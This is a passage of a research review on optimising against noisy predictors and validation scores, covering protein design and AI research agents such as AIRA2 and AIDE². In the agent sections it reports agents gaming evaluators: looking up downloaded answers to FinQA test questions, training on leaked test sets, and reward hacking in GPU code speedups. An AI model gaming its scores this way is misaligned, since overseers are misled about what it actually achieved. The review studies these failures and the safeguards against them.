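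With five or ten mutations, nearly every design from the linear model and the simplest neural network bound antibodies better than the natural protein in this test. The ensembles did equally well, but the individual convolutional networks in them produced few strong binders at ten mutations. Beyond ten mutations, success fell sharply with every predictor. The researchers then retested 20 designs one by one. All five with five to ten mutations bound better than the natural protein, and all five with 20 mutations bound worse. Of the ten designs with 40 to 50 mutations, nine reached the cell surface at least as well as the natural protein, which suggests that they folded, but they did not bind.

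Accuracy on held-out data predicted these results poorly. A network that uses the protein's structure was best at finding the top variants among 121,174 with four mutations, but the simpler models designed better binders with ten mutations. The predictors also seem to have learned to predict a slightly different property from the intended one. The best designs did not bind significantly more strongly at equilibrium. They probably dissociated from the antibody more slowly, and Fahlberg and colleagues suspect that the experiment that produced the training data favoured slow dissociation.

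In *Designing Cell-Type-Specific Promoter Sequences Using Conservative Model-Based Optimization*, Reddy, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested conservative models on a larger scale. A promoter is a stretch of DNA that switches on a gene. The researchers wanted promoters that would work in one of three leukaemia cell lines, Jurkat, K562 and THP1, but not in the other two. They fitted predictors to 17,104 measured promoters, designed 4,000 new ones for each line and measured them together with designs from rival methods. To choose the 4,000, they scored each candidate by the average prediction of an ensemble of 36 other networks minus the standard deviation of those predictions. On average, the designs differed from the nearest training sequence at more than half of their 250 letters.

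The table compares the results with two rank correlations from the original data, one between predicted and measured activity and the other between repeated measurements.

| Cell line | Predicted and measured | Repeated measurements | Designs better than their starting sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkat | 0.67 | 0.74 | 72% |
| K562 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 80% |
| THP1 | 0.54 | 0.48 | Fewer than half |

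The method failed where the predictor was weakest and the measurements were noisiest. The THP1 data also contained few promoters specific to that cell line, which gave the predictor little to learn from, so the failure does not show that the limit for useful guidance lies between 0.54 and 0.67. The best K562 design had a specificity of 5.17, compared with 2.94 for the best promoter in the original data. The 5.17 figure is probably somewhat too high because it is the highest of thousands of measurements.

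The experiment does not show how much the conservative penalty contributed, because Reddy and colleagues pooled candidates from predictors with different values of α, including zero, and did not report the laboratory results for each value. They also compared the method with a traditional one that inserts known control elements into promoters that already have high specificity. The traditional method nearly always made the promoters worse. However, the comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because promoters chosen for their high measurements tend to score lower when measured again, while the conservative method mostly started from mediocre promoters, which are easier to improve.

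### Rounds of fresh measurement

Measuring some of the proposed designs and retraining the predictor on the results corrects its errors in the regions the optimiser has reached. *Iterative deep learning design of human enhancers exploits condensed sequence grammar* applied this to enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity. The researchers trained a predictor on published data, designed enhancers meant to work in only one of two human cell lines, and measured them. After they used the measurements to improve the predictor, the second generation of designs was more specific than the first.

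Researchers can simulate such a campaign with existing data. *Feedback-Calibrated Protein Optimization with Batch-Aligned Tail Arbitration* (2026) starts with 96 measured variants and selects four further batches of 96, updating its predictor with the true values after each batch. The simulation needs no oracle because every value comes from a real experiment. But it can select only variants in the existing data, so it cannot test more distant designs.

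A search's success also depends on how it uses its predictor between measurements. Bian and Xie (2026), in *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization*, tested this on 117 mathematical problems. Their basic method, which estimates slopes from pairs of nearby measurements, solved 67 problems to high accuracy. It solved 84 when a neural network proposed extra steps and the program kept only those that improved the true objective, and 65 when the network's slopes replaced the measured ones.

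Bian and Xie also compared the methods at ten noise levels and found no level at which the network's proposals stopped being useful. Where the proposals did not help, the basic method had stopped early. Adding the same network to a stronger method lowered the number of solved problems from 88 to 86, so even checked proposals help little when the underlying search already does well. These problems had exact formulas and few variables, and the program could check every proposal at once, whereas a laboratory has to make each molecule to check it.

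## AI agents that improve programs by a measured score

Making and measuring a protein takes weeks, but a computer can often run and score a new program within minutes or hours. An AI agent, here meaning a language model that writes and runs code over many steps, can therefore repeat the same loop for days. It writes a new version of a program, scores it, and builds on it only if the score is higher. The score usually comes from a limited set of examples, and a scoring error that favours one version can affect every later one.

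Machine-learning competitions are convenient for studying this loop. On the website Kaggle, entrants receive examples with known answers, train a program to predict the answers, and submit its predictions for a test set whose answers the organisers keep secret. An agent cannot see its test score while it works, so it sets aside some of the known examples and scores each program on those. This validation score is a proxy for the test score, which is the true objective.

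Even a carefully calculated validation score contains sampling noise. If a program is right 80% of the time, its accuracy on 1,000 random examples has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points. If 200 equally good programs made independent mistakes, the highest-scoring one would appear about 3.5 points better than it is. Real programs tend to fail on the same hard examples, which makes the overstatement smaller.

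Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, estimated how often agents miss a medal on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle competitions, because they choose their final program by its validation score. Choosing by test score instead would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. In those additional runs, the agent had written a program good enough for a medal but submitted a different one. The figure somewhat overstates the avoidable loss, because the lead of the program with the best test score is partly due to luck on the test set.

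### Self-reported and hidden scores

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tested whether better scoring could close this gap. In AIRA2, a system from Meta, eight agents work in parallel, each with its own graphics processor, and share a database of scored programs. The system chooses which program an agent should improve next by ranking all N programs and picking the one with rank r with probability proportional to (N − r + 1)⁵. With ten programs, it picks the top-ranked one 45% of the time, so an overrated program at the top becomes the starting point for nearly half of the new versions.

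In the standard system, the researchers split the known examples once, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final program. A separate process calculated every score, and the agents never saw the answers in the other two sets. In a comparison version, each agent chose its own validation examples and reported its own score, as agents in earlier systems did. A third version kept the hidden scores but had the agents write every program from scratch, which amounts to best-of-n with equal compute.

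The table shows the average percentile rank on 30 competitions, where 76 means better than 76% of the other entries. The standard errors are between 3.4 and 4.3 points.

| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed hidden scores | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Fixed hidden scores, every program from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With self-reported scores, two more days of search brought no clear improvement. The rank fell by 0.5 points, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe as a decline, but the drop is far smaller than the standard error, and the share of runs with a medal rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%. With hidden scores, the rank kept improving, even though the agents had less data to train on. In the paper's table, the advantage of hidden scoring is 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72 hours, but the text gives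 13.0 and 18.4.

The last row shows how much the value of guidance depended on the score. After 72 hours, building on earlier programs beat writing new ones by 10.8 points when both used hidden scores. With self-reported scores, a search that built on earlier programs finished 8.9 points behind the independent programs. Part of that deficit may come from choosing the wrong program at the end rather than from the search itself.

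### Did the search memorise its examples?

Earlier studies had attributed such stalls to memorisation, in which a long search collects changes that suit the particular validation examples but do not help on others. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that inconsistent evaluation caused them instead. They compared two ways to choose the final program, either by its score on the set that had guided the search or by its score on the previously unused set. Both sets are random samples of the same size, so they should have about the same sampling noise. If the search had memorised the first set, choosing by the second should give clearly better test results. The difference was marginal, and the test rank kept rising with either set.

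This is good evidence that AIRA2 did not memorise much of its scoring set in 72 hours, although the experiment could have missed an effect of a point or two. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong in earlier systems, because the comparison used only runs with hidden scores. An agent that picks its own validation examples and can see their answers has more ways to overfit, and the researchers did not make the same comparison for such an agent. The self-reported version also dropped hidden answers, fixed splits, outside scoring and a separate set for the final choice all at once, so its results cannot show which of these safeguards mattered.

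The timing does favour their explanation. The version with self-reported scores was already 16.5 points behind after three hours, whereas memorisation through repeated use should build up over time.

Besides noise and memorisation, bugs in the scoring code can mislead a search. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a faulty scoring routine for a competition about predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The routine expected the answers in its data to be numbers, but they were words, so it returned a perfect score for any predictions. The search therefore ranked an unremarkable program as its best. Like the rare junk answers in the earlier reward-model example, such bugs are more likely to turn up the longer a search runs, so a longer search can end with a worse program without memorising anything. The paper lists these bugs under execution noise, but the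 error is a bias because it recurs every time the agent scores that program.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) asks more generally what keeps the gap between validation and true performance small when research agents query the same validation set again and again. A standard bound makes the idea in its title precise. Suppose that a search takes only b bits of information from n validation examples, each scored between 0 and 1. It can then end in at most 2ᵇ different programs. Each program's average score has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), and the largest of N such errors averages at most √(2 log N) times that. The expected overstatement is therefore at most

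√(b × log 2 / (2n)).

For example, if a search tries 100 changes and keeps seven, there are about 16 billion possible patterns of keeping and rejecting, so specifying one takes 34 bits. If the agent learns only whether each change was kept, then with 10,000 validation examples the final score is too high by at most 3.4 percentage points on average. An agent that sees exact scores receives more bits, so the bound is looser.

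### Gaps across six agents

AIRA2's results concern one system, but *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap for six research agents under the same conditions. Each agent had 100 attempts to improve the code for each of 18 machine-learning research tasks, and the researchers repeated every run three times. All agents used the same language model. A shared framework calculated the scores, kept the test data away from the agents, and at the end tested the program with the best validation score.

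The table gives average gains as a share of each measure's full range, so 0.19 would be 19 percentage points of accuracy. The gap is the absolute difference between the validation gain and the test gain.

| Agent | Test gain | Gap | Gap relative to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 | 17% |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 | 15% |
| OpenEvolve | 0.151 | 0.045 | 30% |
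| The AI Scientist v1 | 0.132 | 0.036 | 27% |
| AIRA (an older system than AIRA2) | 0.132 | 0.040 | 30% |

In these runs, most of the measured improvement was real. The absolute difference between validation gain and test gain was not significantly related to how well a run did (rank correlation 0.10). This difference also counts tasks where the test gain was larger, so it does not measure how much the validation scores overstated the improvement. Autoresearch, the simplest agent, keeps any change that raises the validation score and discards the rest, yet it nearly matched the elaborate tree search of The AI Scientist v2.

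### When agents exploit the evaluator

The shared framework in FML-bench left the agents few ways to raise a score dishonestly. Akhbari (2026) points out in *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* that the evaluator is generally the part of a research system most exposed to gaming, because the system optimises its score directly.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When they read the code of all its solutions, they found problems in five of the 11. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a table that matched each test question to its answer. The agent scored a perfect 1.0, while the best published score was 0.78. On a task about what pronouns refer to, all three record-beating runs trained on downloaded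 examples that AIRS-Bench used as its test set. On the other three tasks, the agent had chosen models whose earlier training probably included the test problems or closely related ones.

The other six results appeared sound, and in four of them the agent predicted molecular properties with models it had trained from scratch. Hiding the labels did not prevent the cheating, because the same answers were available on the internet. The cheating solutions gave correct answers, unlike a wrong program that passes incomplete unit tests. The score was misspecified because correct answers were used to measure research skill.

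A loop can also select agents by scores they never see. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, built such a loop, AIDE². One agent repeatedly rewrote the code of a second agent, which then worked on a fixed set of research tasks. The second agent saw only public scores for its solutions, while the loop decided whether to keep each rewrite by grading the solutions on hidden data. In eight days, the loop tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The final grade is probably somewhat too high, because it is the highest of about a hundred noisy grades. The final version did better than the original on four outside benchmarks, but a version from the middle of the run beat both on two of them.

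The researchers then tested for reward hacking, meaning a gain in the measured score without a gain in what the score stands for. Agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, guided by the speed of each piece on its own. The researchers put the resulting code into programs that train neural networks and checked whether the gains carried over. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for an agent that engineers had developed over two years. The fall is encouraging but not precisely measured, because the rates come from 38 cases. It amounts to a drop from 21 cases to 12, and the final agent's lead over the engineers' agent is only three cases.

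It is also unclear which rewrites caused it. One addition was meant to stop the agent from choosing a program with a lucky high score, by penalising scores far from the median of the best candidates. The penalty left the order of the candidates unchanged, so it never affected a choice. Another addition repaired a scoring script that had failed every test case whenever one failed. The repair was sensible, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

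### Noise as a temperature

Srikanth and colleagues warn that one falsely accepted rewrite can spoil all the later work, because the loop builds on it. How often this happens depends on how the loop compares versions. It can score both the current version and the new one afresh each time, or it can score only the new one and compare the result with the stored score that got the current version accepted.

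Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, analyses the first method mathematically. This is a single-author preprint, and several of its registered predictions failed. Let f be a program's true quality. If the error of each score has a Gumbel distribution with scale b, a skewed bell curve, then a new version y replaces the current version x with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β(f(y) − f(x)))), where β = 1/b.

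This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the two versions in place of two answers.

Now suppose that the loop accepted every rewrite. After a long time, each program x would turn up with some frequency π₀(x). Assume also that changes from x to y would then be exactly as common as changes from y to x. Selection disturbs this balance, because it accepts a change from x to y exp(β(f(y) − f(x))) times as readily as the reverse change. The two flows balance again only if each program's frequency is proportional to

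π₀(x) × exp(β × f(x)).

A KL penalty produces the same weighting, with λ in place of 1/β. In physics, 1/β would be a temperature. At a high temperature, quality hardly affects which programs the loop visits, and at a low temperature the loop mostly visits the best ones.

For other kinds of noise the result is an approximation that requires each rewrite to change the program only a little. β is then four times the probability density, at zero, of the difference between two errors. If each error is Gaussian with standard deviation s, their difference has standard deviation √2 × s and density 1/(2√π × s) at zero. This gives

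β = 2/(√π × s), or about 1.13/s.

With s = 0.01, if one program is better than another by 0.01, selection multiplies the ratio of the better program's frequency to the other's by 3.1. Scoring on four times as many examples halves s and doubles β, which raises this factor to 9.6.

The theory implies that a loop with noisy comparisons eventually stops improving. If quality without selection is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², average quality settles at μ + βσ². Running the loop longer does not raise this level, but reducing the noise does, and so does using a model that writes better or more varied programs.

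### Registered predictions and their failures

Li tested the theory mainly on bin packing, where a program places items into bins as they arrive and scores higher the fewer bins it uses. True quality was the average score on 200 fixed problems, and each comparison used a fresh random batch of 1, 4, 16 or 64 of them. Two Claude models proposed new versions of the program after being told to improve it, make a small edit or rewrite it. For each setting, Li first ran the loop without selection to estimate π₀ and β, then registered the predicted level before starting the search.

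The main prediction failed. In 150 steps, the search gained only 62% to 88% of the predicted improvement over the unselected average when the models edited the existing program, but 109% to 119% when they wrote new programs. Larger batches led to better programs in six of seven settings, but any theory of selection under noise would predict that. One setting used a travelling-salesman task instead of bin packing, and its results varied too much between runs to test the predicted level.

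Li then noticed that the shortfall was larger when a new version's quality depended more on its predecessor's, and registered further tests.

| Registered test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two new bin-packing settings should gain about 115% (rewriting) and 77% (small edits) of the predicted improvement | They gained 119% and 62%. Both passed the registered rule, but the second failed after a correction to the standard error |
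| With small edits, programs found by a search should be harder to improve than equally good ones found without selection | Passed, but narrowly failed after Li corrected a sampling bias |
| If the search is merely slow, small-edit runs should get closer to the predicted level between 150 and 300 steps | Inconclusive for both models |
| If the search is merely slow, runs with the general instruction to improve should reach the level by 300 steps | Not rejected for one model, narrowly rejected for the other |
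| If the search is merely slow, runs that start from a very good program should stay near the level | Failed in all four cases, which ended 0.0024 to 0.0043 below it |
| Good programs that a search had selected should lose quality faster than equally good ones from unselected runs | Inconclusive over the first 50 steps, passed over steps 100–150, and passed narrowly over steps 250–300 |
| The link between shortfall and dependence on the predecessor should carry over to writing prompts | Failed, with the opposite pattern |

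The differences look tiny because all the bin-packing programs score close to 0.95. In the test of selected programs, those programs had lost 0.0019 by steps 100–150, and the others had lost 0.0003. After 300 steps, the difference between the groups depended on individual programs. When one starting program was left out at a time, the test still passed in only four of twelve cases.

In the prompt test, a Claude model wrote instructions for a task about counting letters in lists of words. The theory predicted accuracies of 47% with small edits and 67% with bold changes, but the search reached 76% and 78%. Li suggests, but has not tested, that a poor estimate of π₀ caused the mismatch. Without selection, small edits steadily lowered the prompts' accuracy from 61% to about 41%. The sample Li used for the prediction contained no prompt better than 73%, so no reweighting of it could predict an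 average above that. The search may also have picked prompts with lucky scores, because Li ran each prompt only once and treated the result as its true accuracy.

These results do not refute the mathematics, which describes the long run and assumes a balance between opposite changes that language models may not satisfy. In the bin-packing runs, loops that started from different programs had generally not reached a common level after 300 steps, so they cannot show whether the predicted long-run level is correct. A developer can use β to tell which way a larger batch will move the result, but the predicted level is not reliable enough to plan a search.

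### Stored or refreshed scores

Storing the winner's score instead of measuring it again halves the number of evaluations per step, but any lucky error in the score stays there. A new version has to beat the stored score, so each accepted score is the highest so far, and the stored score increasingly overstates the program's quality. In Li's simulations with s = 1, where quality without selection has standard deviation 1, the stored score was 1.98 too high after 32 evaluations and 3.62 too high after 8,192.

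This did not make the chosen programs worse in the simulations. The table shows their true quality for equal numbers of evaluations. Independent sampling is best-of-n.

| Noise s | Evaluations | Refreshed scores | Stored score | Independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 1.45 |
| 1 | 512 | 1.17 | 2.03 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 32,768 | 1.13 | 4.26 | 2.92 |
| 1/3 | 32 | 1.39 | 2.06 | 1.96 |
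| 1/3 | 512 | 3.63 | 6.01 | 2.88 |
| 1/3 | 32,768 | 3.64 | 10.41 | 3.92 |

With refreshed scores, the loop levels off as the theory predicts, and with s = 1 it never does as well as best-of-n. An inflated record acts as a threshold that keeps getting stricter, which rejects many good versions but also nearly all bad ones. This strictness helps in this model because large improvements always remain possible.

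In an exploratory bin-packing run with a language model, the advantage disappeared. The table shows the true quality of the programs after 100 or 200 steps and how much the stored score overstated it.

| Batch size | Quality, refreshed scores | Quality, stored score | Overstatement of the stored score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9505 | 0.9503 | 0.0151 |
| 4 | 0.9509 | 0.9508 | 0.0099 |
| 16 | 0.9535 | 0.9521 | 0.0033 |
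| 64 | 0.9551 | 0.9544 | 0.0015 |

With a batch of one, the overstatement was about three times the difference in quality between the smallest and largest batches. At equal numbers of steps, refreshing the scores clearly helped only with the largest batch. At equal numbers of evaluations, it made no clear difference. Loops with stored scores nearly stopped accepting new versions in the second half of the runs, averaging 0 to 1.5, compared with 5.5 to 13 for loops with refreshed scores.

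Li's likely explanation is that refreshed comparisons test both versions on the same problems, so an easy batch favours neither. Comparing against a stored score from a different batch nearly doubled the standard deviation of the measured difference in these runs, from 0.0062 to 0.0116. A lucky high score that no later version can beat would also produce a stall like the one in AIRA2's self-reported runs, but nobody has tested whether this caused it.

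### Safeguards

Once someone has prepared the data, it takes little effort to hide the labels and score predictions outside the agent's control. These measures rule out faulty scoring routines like the one that gave every prediction a perfect score, but they cannot protect a test whose answers the agent can download, so the researchers still had to read the code.

Fixed splits make scores comparable because every program is scored on the same examples, but a program that fits those examples by luck keeps its advantage in every comparison. Hu and Tang, whose loops rewrite a language model's instructions, tried drawing new examples each round in one setting, and it did not raise the final accuracy.

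In AIRA2, setting aside a tenth of the labelled examples for the final choice made little difference. Separate data are more clearly useful for measuring how much a loop has really achieved. Hu and Tang scored the first and the current instructions on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop itself. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 percentage points, which is still large enough to hide a small gain.

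Using separate data to approve each change worked less well. Hu and Tang tested a rule that chose the best candidate on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also beat the current version on the other half. With 16 questions in total, these loops ended 1.6 points below loops that accepted any measured improvement, with a standard error of 1.2. Stricter statistical tests lost 7 to 12 points of real improvement on a question-classification task because, with so few questions, they rejected many real gains as well as many false ones.

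Larger evaluation batches most consistently made the reported scores more accurate. In Hu and Tang's registered study, the final score exceeded accuracy on other questions by 13 to 20 points when the loop used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. The effect on real performance depended on the task. On question classification, the larger set added 10.5 points for a small model and 6.4 for a larger one, but on school maths problems it made no clear difference.

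A larger batch also leaves fewer attempts within the same budget. Hu and Tang measured this with GEPA, which improves instructions by having a language model reflect on its failures. With 2,250 evaluations, GEPA found 91 candidates when it validated them on 16 questions and nine when it used 256. The real gains on question classification were still similar, at 18.5 points with 16 questions and 19.0 with 256. When they restarted GEPA from its best program, it reported a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks with 16 questions, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 questions, it reported gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.
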